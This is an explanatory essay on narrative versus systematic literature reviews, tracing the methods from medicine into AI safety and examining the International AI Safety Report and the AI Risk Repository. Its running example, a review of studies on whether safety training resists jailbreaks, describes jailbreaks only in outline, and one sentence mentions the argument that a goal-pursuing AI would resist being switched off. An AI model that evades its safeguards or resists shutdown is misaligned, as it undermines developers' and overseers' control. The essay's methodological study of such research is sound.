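# Narrative expert reviews and systematic review methods in AI safety

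## What systematic and narrative reviews are

A literature review gathers the existing research on a subject and summarizes what it shows as a whole. Researchers read reviews before starting their own studies, and doctors, officials and company staff read them because they have no time to read the studies themselves. A good review also compares conflicting results and looks for the reason they conflict, which no single study can do. But reviewers can miss studies, pick the ones that support their views, or give weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and a reader who does not know the literature is unlikely to notice.

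In a narrative review, reviewers choose, weigh and interpret sources by their own judgment, without a fixed search procedure. In a systematic review, they answer a stated question using a procedure for search, selection and analysis that they set out in advance and report in enough detail for others to repeat.

In *Systematic review or scoping review*, Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) call narrative reviews "traditional literature reviews". These reviews draw on research reports, conceptual and theoretical writing, and the history of an idea. Munn and colleagues consider them subjective because they depend heavily on what the author already knew, and grant them only some use as overviews. Munn and colleagues work at the Joanna Briggs Institute, which publishes guidance on systematic and scoping reviews, so their judgment is not neutral. An author's prior knowledge is also why editors ask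 experts to write narrative reviews.

AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has both narrative and systematic reviews. The International AI Safety Report is based on the judgment of a large panel of experts, while the AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of risks from AI, is based on a systematic search.

### The steps of a systematic review

*Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (Kitchenham, 2007) divides a systematic review into planning, conducting and reporting. For example, suppose a team wants to know whether safety training protects language models, the programs behind chatbots, against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse.

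The team begins with the question, which Kitchenham considers the most important part of a systematic review because every later step is meant to help answer it. She recommends framing it under five headings: population, intervention, comparison, outcome and context. Here the population is chat models, and the intervention is extra training on known jailbreaks. The comparison is the same model without that training, the outcome is the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the context is a test with jailbreaks that were not in the model's training.

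The team next writes a protocol, which is the plan of the review. It contains the question, the search terms, the databases, the inclusion criteria (the rules for which documents enter the review), the form for recording data and the method of analysis. Many teams register the protocol publicly before they start. Kitchenham argues that without a protocol, the researchers' expectations may drive the choice of studies. She still allows changes to the plan, and teams often refine their criteria and forms once they have seen some of the material.

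Third, the team runs its search terms through three databases and gets 640 records. A record is the index entry for one document, usually its title and abstract. After the team removes 140 duplicates, 500 records remain.

Two members of the team then screen the 500 records independently, comparing each title and abstract with the inclusion criteria, and discard 440. They read the other 60 documents in full and exclude 42, noting why: 22 had no comparison model, 13 tested only jailbreaks from the training data, and 7 gave too little detail to judge. The team then follows the references and citations of the remaining 18 studies, a technique known as snowballing, and finds 2 more, for a total of 20.

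Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the team found. If 25 eligible studies existed, the team's recall would be 20 out of 25, or 80 percent. The database search alone would have reached 72 percent. In practice, recall is hard to measure because the team doesn't know how many eligible studies exist.

Extraction means copying the same items from every study: the model and its version, the number of test prompts, the number of attempts per prompt, and the results with and without the training. Coding means assigning each study to defined categories so the team can compare and count the studies. In the example, 12 studies tested jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and 8 tested jailbreaks that take place over several messages.

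Quality appraisal is a structured judgment of how much a study's result can be trusted, given its design. For each study, the team asks whether the test jailbreaks were really new to the model and whether a person checked the software that graded the answers. Nine of the 20 studies pass on both counts.

The last step is synthesis, where the appraisal starts to affect the conclusion. All eleven weaker studies report that the training helped, but only five of the nine stronger ones do. Counting every study gives 16 out of 20 in favour, or 80 percent, while counting only the stronger ones gives 56 percent.

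When several studies have measured the same effect in compatible ways, the team can also combine their results in a meta-analysis. One common method weights each result by one over the square of its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. Suppose one study finds that the training cuts the success rate of jailbreaks by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and another finds a cut of 20 points, with a standard error of 4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the pooled estimate is (10 × 1/4 + 20 × 1/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 12 points. Its standard error is about 1.8, smaller than that of either study, and this gain in precision is the main reason to pool results. The calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same underlying effect, so the pooled estimate is meaningless if they tested different things.

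Many systematic reviews compare their studies in prose instead of pooling the results statistically. Methodologists call this narrative synthesis. The name is confusing because the review is still systematic, with its search and selection criteria fixed in advance.

Systematic reviews take a great deal of work, and Kitchenham names the extra effort as their major disadvantage. She also concedes that searches of digital libraries are almost impossible to replicate exactly, which limits how far others can repeat the work.

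### Scoping, rapid and living reviews

A scoping review uses a systematic search to map what researchers have studied, usually without judging the quality of each study. Munn and colleagues recommend it for exploring broad or emerging subjects, clarifying how authors use a term, and preparing for a later systematic review. They add that a scoping review that doesn't assess bias provides little concrete guidance.

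A rapid review is a systematic review with some steps shortened to save time, for example by using one screener instead of two. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024) say the methods should still be transparent and reproducible. In *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance*, Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024) explain how to shorten the steps in reviews of whether a treatment works.

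A living review is one that its authors update at intervals as new work appears.

### Why medicine changed its practice

Medicine long relied on narrative reviews by eminent specialists. Two studies did much to discredit that habit.

In *The medical review article* (1987), Cynthia Mulrow assessed 50 reviews published in four major medical journals in the year to June 1986 against eight criteria she had adapted from published guidelines. Seventeen met three of the criteria, 32 met four or five, and one met six. Forty reviews clearly stated their purpose and 37 their conclusions, but only one clearly specified how its information had been identified, selected and validated. In *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews*, Huth recalls that as editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* he first rejected Mulrow's paper, then published it with an editorial asking for more rigour.

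Medical reviews were slow to improve. In *The medical review article revisited* (1999), McAlister, Clark, Mulrow and colleagues appraised 158 reviews published in six general medical journals in 1996. Two met all ten of their criteria, and the median review met one.

These counts concern only method. An expert who never describes a search may still reach the right answer, and Mulrow's study could not show whether the fifty reviews had. Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, examined that question for heart attack treatments. They collected the randomised trials of each treatment and reran the meta-analysis with each new trial, a technique called cumulative meta-analysis, to find when the accumulated trials first showed that the treatment worked. They then compared those dates with the advice in review articles and textbook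 chapters. Two of the authors read this material and settled disagreements by discussion.

The experts' recommendations lagged years behind the trial evidence, as Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers recount in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve blood clots, gained the recommendation of more than half the experts 13 years after the trials could have shown that the drugs worked. Even after the trials had established a fall in deaths of about 20 percent (an odds ratio of 0.78, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.90), 14 reviews left the treatment out or described it as experimental. For antiplatelet drugs, which keep clots from forming, the delay was ten years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might do harm.

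Antman and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, and they had chosen a field that suited the method, because heart-attack researchers had run many randomised trials of the same drugs and counted the same outcome, death. Rennie and Chalmers limit their conclusion to that field, writing that the old system of reviews did not work "at least as far as treatment for myocardial infarction was concerned". Within that limit the result is hard to dismiss, because the delay affected treatments that could have kept patients alive.

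The Cochrane Collaboration already supported the reform. In 1987 the physician Archie Cochrane had praised a systematic review of trials of care in pregnancy and childbirth and urged other specialties to copy its methods. The first Cochrane Centre opened in Oxford in 1992, and the Collaboration followed in 1993 (Cochrane, 2023). It is a non-profit network that prepares systematic reviews of health care and tries to keep them up to date. Its founders drew heavily on the heart-attack findings. One of them, Iain Chalmers, told a House of Lords committee that the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still treated the benefit of thrombolysis as unproven five years after a systematic review had demonstrated it. *The Sunday Times* put the story on its front page in February 1995.

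Reporting standards came later. PRISMA, short for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses, appeared in 2009, and *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) revised it. PRISMA consists of a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram. Authors who follow it report the full search strategy for every database, state how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently, name any automation tools, and disclose changes to the protocol. The flow diagram shows how many records the review started with and how many studies it included, which for the jailbreak example would be 640 and 20.

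PRISMA covers only how a review is reported, and Page and colleagues warn against using it to judge how well the review was conducted. A review that complies with PRISMA may still have asked a poor question or searched the wrong places, but compliance gives readers the information to find out. Page and colleagues wrote PRISMA mainly for studies of health interventions, though they consider many of its items applicable elsewhere.

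### The route into computing

Barbara Kitchenham brought systematic reviews to software engineering. In *Procedures for Performing Systematic Reviews* (2004), she adapted three sets of medical guidelines for researchers who, by her account, had relatively few empirical studies to review and less rigorous methods than medicine. In the 2007 guidelines, she and Stuart Charters added the difficulty that companies own much of the data.

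That later version also draws on social science textbooks. Kitchenham justifies this with a comparison in which David Budgen and colleagues interviewed practitioners in several disciplines and scored how closely their experimental practice resembled that of software engineering, with 1 for perfect agreement. Education scored 0.83 and clinical medicine 0.17. Software engineers can seldom run randomised trials or keep participants from knowing which tool they are using, and participants' skill affects the results. A Cochrane team can often restrict its review to randomised trials, but Kitchenham expected software engineers to have too few studies to do the same and to need ways of combining very different types of study.

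da Silva and colleagues (2011) found that most of the software engineering systematic reviews they examined had not evaluated the quality of their primary studies. Software engineers had adopted the search but often left out quality evaluation, the step that changed the answer from 80 to 56 percent in the jailbreak example.

### The evidence in AI safety

AI safety differs even more from medicine in how its research is published. Its researchers publish at conferences, but much of their work appears first, or only, as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Companies that build AI systems issue their own reports, including system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards of a new model. Other researchers post arguments and results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Reviewers call everything outside peer-reviewed publication grey literature. In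 most sciences it is a supplement, but in AI safety it makes up a good part of the primary material.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) followed the PRISMA guidelines to review how researchers test language models for ability and safety. They found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates, screened the remaining 2,207, assessed 389 studies in full and kept 373. They tracked 24 items of grey literature separately and kept 11 for context, without counting them as primary studies. They reason that a system card is good authority on the tests a developer says it ran, but not independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

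Evidence in AI safety differs from medical evidence in kind as much as in where it is published. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence used in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) into seven families: empirical tests, studies of a model's inner mechanisms, comparisons with other systems, expert judgment, formal proof, data from use in the field, and modelling. A reviewer of AI safety may therefore have to consider a mathematical proof alongside a panel's opinion, while a medical reviewer who collects randomised trials deals with one study design.

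The existing experiments test AI systems that change. A heart drug trial from the 1970s is still relevant to patients today because human hearts are much the same, but developers replace language models with new ones. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may also update a model without the consent of the organisation that relies on it, so a safety assessment may describe a system no longer in use. They add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that evaluators often lack a settled standard of correct behaviour.

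Repeated measurements of the same effect are also scarce. Ulurmak and Kurban calculated no pooled estimate because the studies in their set used different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), different assumptions about the attacker and different graders. For example, if a jailbreak works on 5 percent of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5 percent, while a team that allows fifty independent attempts and needs only one to succeed will report 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Both figures are correct for the same model, but their average would not be a meaningful estimate.

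Much of the AI safety literature involves no experiments. Some of it makes conceptual arguments, such as that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. A reviewer can examine the premises of such an argument and whether the conclusion follows, but a checklist for trials covers neither. Other work estimates when AI systems will reach some ability or how likely a catastrophe is, and reviewers can't check these forecasts against outcomes until the date has passed.

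Medicine's reasons for abandoning the expert review therefore do not automatically apply to AI safety, and four points remain in dispute. Advocates of formal searches expect them to catch studies that an expert overlooks, while sceptics reply that much of the important work is not in databases. A protocol may keep reviewers from favouring the studies they like, or their preferences may instead shape the question, the criteria and the categories. Every review starts to go out of date once the search ends, and a slow one may be finished only after the models it covers are no longer in use. Language models might do much of the searching, screening and coding, which would remove the systematic method's greatest drawback if their errors were rare enough and easy enough to detect.

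## The case for reviews built on expert judgment

Medicine never gave up expert reviews entirely. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews* (Faggion, Bakas and Wasiak, 2017) counted both kinds in five leading medical journals. Systematic reviews made up 72 percent in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which had published Mulrow's criticism thirty years earlier, but only 11 percent in *The Lancet* and none in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Faggion and colleagues argued that systematic reviews should be the first choice for clinical questions, because their strict method may make them less biased.

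The health researchers Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018), in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?*, drew a different lesson from the same figures. They thought the usual ranking of evidence, which places systematic reviews above narrative ones, did not match what the editors of leading journals treat as the best account of a subject, and they concluded that the ranking was wrong. They claim that the two kinds of review answer different questions, not that narrative reviews are superior. Their paper is an argument with one worked example, and it does not test whether narrative reviews reach better conclusions.

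### Questions that need interpretation

Greenhalgh and colleagues separate questions that need data from questions that need clarification and insight. Finding out whether a drug lowers the death rate in a defined group of patients requires data, and they accept that a systematic review may be the best way to do it. Explaining why clinics make little use of a promising technology requires insight, because the reasons may lie in staffing, regulation or patients' lives, which trials of the technology did not measure.

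Their example is the use of telehealth, or remote care through technology, for patients with heart failure. Greenhalgh had reviewed that literature and found seven systematic reviews of other systematic reviews, 32 further systematic reviews covering hundreds of studies, and six very large trials. Almost all ended with a call for more research on the same narrow question, the size of telehealth's effect. Greenhalgh concluded that clinics had been slow to adopt telehealth for clinical, professional and institutional reasons, which another trial comparing patients with and without the technology was unlikely to explain. Researchers had paid little attention to patients' priorities, their other illnesses, or how clinics would have to reorganise.

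The example shows how researchers across a whole field can answer one question with great care and neglect more useful ones. It also lends some support to systematic methods, because Greenhalgh could say what researchers had neglected only because she had a good count of what they had studied, which requires a thorough search.

The same thing could happen to the team that reviewed safety training in the jailbreak example. Twelve of the 20 studies it included tested jailbreaks that fit in one message. An expert might object that people who misuse a model often break a harmful request into smaller steps, so even a precise average for single messages would answer only a minor question. The team's protocol has no step that would reveal this problem.

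Greenhalgh and colleagues also argue that narrative reviews can be methodical, and they describe several kinds with explicit methods and quality standards. In a realist review, the reviewer asks which mechanism produces a result and under what circumstances. For instance, peer influence may help people stop smoking where society disapproves of smoking, but fail where people regard it as sophisticated. In a meta-narrative review, the reviewer traces how different groups of researchers have understood a subject over time. AI safety could use reviews of that kind, because its researchers use the same words to mean different things. "Misalignment", for example, is a conflict between what an AI system tends to do and what people want, but those people may be the developers, the users, a community or society as a whole. A reviewer who averaged studies of misalignment without separating these meanings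 would be combining results about different things.

### Evidence of unlike kinds

Ulurmak and Kurban could not pool even the benchmark results in their review, and most policy questions about AI draw on a wider mix of evidence than benchmarks. Reviewers in other fields have chosen the narrative form because their evidence was mixed. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* is a narrative review of how the committees that approve research form their opinions. It was meant to combine moral philosophy with empirical studies, and it argues that no single quality appraisal could cover both. It nevertheless documents its search strategy and inclusion criteria.

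Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) worked with a similar mixture of evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest expert review in the field. They had robust empirical evidence on harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that may come from future AI systems, they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. On biological weapons, they knew that AI systems could give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 after being unable to rule out that their new models would help novices build such weapons. But they found it hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back. Specialists can reason about these facts together and state which missing fact matters most, even though no formula turns them into one estimate of the danger.

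An expert may also know things about a study that a screener would not learn from its abstract. Suppose a much-cited paper reports that a jailbreak works on 80 percent of harmful requests, and that the grading software counted every reply without a refusal as a success. Another researcher reads 100 of the "successful" replies, finds only 30 that would help anyone do harm, and reports this in a forum post that few people read. If those 100 are typical, the jailbreak works on only 24 percent of requests. A team that accepts only peer-reviewed papers would keep the 80 percent figure and discard the post. A careful quality appraisal could catch the error, but only if someone who understood grading software had added a question to the appraisal form about how successes were counted.

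Trusting experts to judge which studies matter is the most attractive part of the case for expert reviews, but it also has the worst record. The specialists who left clot-dissolving drugs out of their reviews trusted their own judgment in this way, and Oxman and Guyatt found that reviewers with more expertise tended to write less rigorous reviews.

Greenhalgh and colleagues concede that a narrative reviewer may "cherry pick" evidence to support a view, but they reply that a good reviewer deliberately selects evidence that bears on the decisions people have to make. They also doubt that a fixed procedure removes bias, because someone still has to choose the question. They cite a study of systematic reviews that a national centre in Norway had produced for policymakers. Most of those reviews had evidence on only a fraction of the relevant policy questions. They think every interpreter has a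 standpoint and should state it so readers can allow for it.

That remedy is incomplete, because a reader who knows a reviewer's standpoint may suspect that the selection is slanted but cannot check without knowing what the reviewer left out. *SANRA*, which presents a scale for scoring the quality of narrative reviews, is more cautious than Greenhalgh and colleagues. It predicts that narrative reviews will remain important in medicine and expresses hope that the good ones will, but it acknowledges that their quality varies widely and that systematic reviews are better at answering specific questions.

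### Early expert reviews in AI safety

An expert review usually begins with the choice of an author. The author starts from work they already know, follows references, asks colleagues what is missing, and settles on a structure. The author then looks for work to fill its gaps, and other specialists comment on the draft. Journals that want more authority recruit a group. Greenhalgh and colleagues mention a *Lancet* commission on liver disease whose organisers looked for experts from many disciplines to get the strongest evidence.

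The early reviews of AI safety had one author or a few. Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter published *AGI Safety Literature Review* in 2018. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a future AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks. Everitt and his co-authors wanted to give readers an accessible and up-to-date collection of references. They took a list of problems from AI safety groups' published research agendas and described the work on each. These problems included how to specify the right goals and how to keep a system open to correction. The review gave no search terms or inclusion criteria, but this was a smaller weakness than it would be now because the field was still small enough for a few specialists to know much of it.

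From 2016 to 2021, a forum author who writes as Larks reviewed each year's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Writing for donors, Larks went through what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the organisation's budget. The list of organisations served as a rough inclusion rule. Larks apologised in advance to researchers whose useful work Larks had overlooked or misread. Larks presented the reviews as one well-informed person's opinion, which comes close to the openness about standpoint that Greenhalgh and colleagues recommend. However, one person can keep up with a field only while it stays small.

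### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting series of reports. Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition and more than 100 to the 2026 edition.

A writing team of over 30 people, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, drafts the text. Outside specialists read early drafts on their subjects. The team then sends a consolidated draft to an advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The 24 senior advisers in 2026 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The 18 companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers consider all the comments and make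 changes "where appropriate".

Bengio and colleagues describe the panel as having nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". In a summary published with the report, they specify that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member. The United States had a member on the 2025 panel but has none on the 2026 list.

Governments nominate the panel members, but the panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers keep full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations. These rules protect the writers from political pressure and leave the choice of evidence to their judgment.

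In the 2025 edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, gave some guidance on that choice. The field moves quickly, so the writers did not require peer review, but they undertook to cite only high-quality sources. The introduction lists six indicators of quality:

- the source makes an original contribution that advances the field;
- it engages fully with earlier research and interprets it accurately;
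- it discusses possible objections in good faith;
- it describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically;
- it makes its methodological limitations clear;
- it has been influential among scientists.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) condenses this list to originality, impact, and transparency about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. That is a fair summary. Bommasani was in the writing group for both editions, so he knows the process firsthand but is not an independent judge of it.

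The six indicators are not the same as inclusion criteria, because Bengio does not say whether a source had to meet all of them, who decided, or which sources failed. Some of them also work against the advantages that defenders claim for experts. A preference for influential papers counts against important posts that few people have read, and a preference for original contributions may count against replications, which are often the best check on a surprising result.

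Bengio and colleagues do not repeat the list in the introduction to the 2026 edition. They say that they drew on a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. Their account of the process covers who wrote the text, who commented and who had the final decision. It gives no databases, search terms, inclusion criteria or count of the documents considered, so a reader could not use it to repeat the review.

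Readers can at least check the sources the writers included. The 2026 edition has more than 1,100 numbered references. An asterisk marks each one published by an AI company or with more than half of its authors working at one. AI companies supply much of the evidence on their own products, and the asterisks let readers see at once whether a claim depends on these companies.

The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the writers limited it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they made the change because emerging risks are highly uncertain and a UN panel will consider the broader ones. Some readers will disagree with the choice, but they can see it because a note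 in the report explains what the writers left out.

Expert control also allowed the team to add material that a systematic reviewer could not easily have included without amending the protocol. Little research existed on how AI might develop by 2030, so the writers worked with the OECD on four scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In the 2025 edition, Bengio added a note about test results that OpenAI had released after the writers' deadline.

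The team could also describe disagreements among experts. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages. Early studies found no effect on overall employment, but they did find some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A policymaker learns more from that account than from an average of the economists' estimates.

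### The climate panel and the UN panel

Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but thinks AI still lacks a way of forming scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to provide one modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has produced six major assessments. It is a useful comparison with the AI report because both depend on expert judgment.

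According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate IPCC authors and submit the nominees' CVs and publications. A bureau of experts then selects authors by expertise, while balancing regions, gender, institutions and disciplines. The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. They settle disagreements by discussion over repeated meetings, without voting. Each report goes through several rounds of outside review. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to examine the whole process.

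When IPCC authors cannot agree, they may describe the competing interpretations, and they express uncertainty in terms with defined probabilities, such as "likely" for at least 66 percent. In the executive summary of the 2026 AI report, Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", without giving a range. Some readers will take "likely" to mean slightly better than even odds, and others near certainty. With a fixed scale, readers would know what the experts had judged and later reviewers could check it against events, although the judgment itself would be no more accurate.

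Other parts of the IPCC's process would be harder to copy. Its assessments come about every five years, while the AI report's writers collected evidence up to December 2025 and published in February 2026. Governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This commits them to its conclusions but also lets them influence the wording, which the governments behind the AI report cannot do.

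In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose design draws on the IPCC. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. In 2025, Bommasani thought the panel's exact function was unclear and, after President Trump's remarks at the UN that September, doubted its future. Like much of the IPCC's procedure, the panel's founding rules are meant to earn trust through who is selected, but they do little to show how members will choose their sources.

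### What readers cannot see

The main objection to all these reviews is that readers cannot see what the experts left out. If a report does not mention a study, the writers may have read it and found it weak, judged it irrelevant, disliked its conclusion, or never heard of it. The International AI Safety Report does not list the studies it rejected, whereas in the jailbreak example a reader could learn that the team rejected 22 documents for lacking a comparison model.

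Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised this objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), about a week after the 2025 edition appeared. He complained that the edition listed risks without explaining how they were chosen or how complete the list was. His larger complaint was that it treated safety as a technical property of AI models and gave too little weight to system safety, his own field.

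System safety engineers study a whole system, including its software, operators, managers and the rules they follow. They distinguish safety from reliability. Aircraft weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying can remain safe because pilots receive new measurements and are trained for sudden changes. A face recognition program may be almost perfectly accurate and still do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe concludes that nobody can establish the safety of an AI model by testing the model alone.

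The 2025 writers did not entirely neglect system safety. Dobbe acknowledges that they recommended it at the start of their chapter on managing risk, and calls this encouraging. He objects that it did not reach the executive summary and had little effect on the rest of the report. Dobbe has an interest in the matter, since he is asking for more attention to his own field. But his complaint about the list of risks is still valid, because the writers could have explained how they made it.

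The 2026 edition includes some of what he asked for. It lists system safety analysis among the methods for assessing risk, and its glossary explains systems-theoretic process analysis, a way of finding hazards in the interactions between people, machines and their surroundings. It also defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, where the 2025 edition defined it as one that avoids harmful outputs. But its definition of an AI system still covers only models and other technical components, such as a chat interface, and not the people who use them.

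Bengio and colleagues thank Dobbe as one of about 70 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. In 2024 he had written a paper on hazard analysis for AI with Shalaleh Rismani, who became one of the edition's four core writers, and AJung Moon, who was another informal reviewer. The published record does not show whether any of the three brought about the changes, but their involvement shows how an expert process can correct itself by bringing in people who know the missing literature. The weakness is that someone has to notice the gap first. Dobbe published a long criticism, but researchers in a less visible field might not have been heard.

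Defenders of expert panels could argue that enough reviewers will find the important omissions without a protocol, but this depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each of 100 independent reviewers has a 5 percent chance of noticing that a certain study is missing, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. But reviewers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to miss the same things. If this overlap makes the 100 equivalent to only ten independent reviewers, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

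The list of contributors overstates the number of independent checks on the 2026 edition. Thirty civil society organisations reviewed that edition, and at least five of them also had a member on the writing team: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Carnegie Endowment. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the writers also consulted people from many countries and disciplines.

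Having the right expert on the list may not be enough either. John McDermid of the University of York, a specialist in safety-critical software, was a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, yet its executive summary does not mention system safety. The writers decide what to do about the gaps reviewers point out, and Bengio and colleagues do not say which comments they rejected or why.

Even with a protocol, the 2025 writers might have faced Dobbe's criticism, because a search for "AI safety" could have missed work by engineers who write about "hazard analysis" and never use the other term. But Dobbe could then have pointed to the missing search term, and the writers could have run the search again. Reviewers can do much of what a protocol does, and they can also catch misreadings that no search would reveal, but they cannot give readers a search record to check. The IPCC partly makes up for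 this by publishing its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Bengio and colleagues could do the same without giving up any discretion.

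## The case for reviews built on a protocol

Suppose 20 studies of a safety technique exist, and half of them favour it. A reviewer who already believes in the technique cites nine of the ten favourable studies and six of the ten unfavourable ones. Readers see 15 studies, 60 percent of them favourable, and cannot tell that the true share is 50 percent. This can happen without dishonesty, because people find fault more readily with results they did not expect, and a small difference in strictness is enough to skew which studies are cited.

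A protocol makes it harder to select studies for their results because the team commits to its rules before it knows which studies they will exclude. If the rules require a comparison model, the team has to reject every study without one, including those whose results it likes. This rule may still exclude some good studies, and it may happen to exclude more from one side than the other, but it applies to every study alike and readers know what it is.

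Readers can also check a review built on a protocol. *Guidelines for reading literature reviews* (Oxman and Guyatt, 1988) advised doctors to look at how reviewers defined the question, how thoroughly they searched, how they chose and assessed the studies, and how they combined the results. Doctors can follow this advice only if the reviewers report those steps. A critic such as Dobbe can then rerun the search with a different term or criterion and find out how much an omission matters.

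A written procedure also helps a new team take over the work. They can run the same search from the date of the last one, apply the same criteria, and add the new studies to the old table. The yearly reviews of alignment research by Larks depended on Larks's own reading, and the series ended when Larks stopped.

Reviews built on a protocol still need experts, because someone who knows the field has to write the question and the criteria. But supporters of protocols argue that expertise is not a substitute for method, and there is some evidence on this from medicine.

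### Expertise and rigour

In *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences*, Oxman recalls a 1980s survey that asked medical journal editors how they evaluated reviews. Most relied on the author's expertise rather than the review's methods. One editor explained that his committee controlled the quality of a manuscript in advance by choosing qualified reviewers to write it.

Oxman and Guyatt (1993), in *The science of reviewing research*, found that reviewers with more expertise tended to write less rigorous reviews. This may be because specialists with settled views see little point in searching for studies that contradict them, and because senior researchers have less time to search.

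The finding depends on the scoring of rigour, which might be a matter of taste. In a separate study, Oxman, Guyatt and colleagues asked three research assistants, three clinicians with research training and three experts in research methods to score reviews on ten items, including overall scientific quality. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly. Of the 40 coefficients, 36 were above 0.5 and 24 were above 0.7. On most items, the research assistants agreed with one another about as well as the experts did. Judging a review's method therefore seems to depend more on clear questions than on seniority.

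The heart-attack research by Antman and colleagues is better evidence about correctness, which is different from rigour. Both findings are several decades old and come from medicine, and neither shows that AI experts make the same mistakes.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 documents that classify the risks of AI. Twenty were narrative reviews or surveys of earlier work, seven were systematic reviews, and seven drew on consultations with experts. Another 25 did not describe their method in any detail. Only eight of the 65 explicitly defined "risk".

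The 65 documents include two of the expert reviews already discussed, Everitt's review of AGI safety and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Slattery and colleagues divided AI risks into 24 types and recorded which types each document covered. Everitt's review covered five, the International AI Safety Report covered 11, and the median document covered eight. No document covered more than 19. A narrow scope is not necessarily a fault. Everitt, for example, set out to write only about AGI. But a policymaker who relied on any one of these documents would miss several types of risk that other authors described, and would probably not realise it.

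### The Repository's question and search

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example in AI safety of a review with a protocol. The team wanted to find the AI risks that other authors had already classified and put them in one list with consistent terms, because authors often use the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

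The team registered its protocol in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers post their plans and data. A document qualified only if its main aim was to propose a new framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks, and if those risks applied across several places and industries. The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials because pilot searches suggested these would add many records but few relevant ones. It also excluded documents that were not in English, dealt with a single industry or tool, or only discussed other people's classifications.

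The search covered titles, abstracts and keywords. A record had to contain at least one term from each of three groups:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI";
- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom";
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

On 4 April 2024 the team ran this search in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and on seven preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. The search returned 13,171 records.

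Readers can find faults in a published search string. Slattery and colleagues list "overview" among their search terms, but the string they printed omits it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* came from an expert's suggestion instead of the search. The missing word may not be the reason, but anyone can add it, repeat the search and see what else appears.

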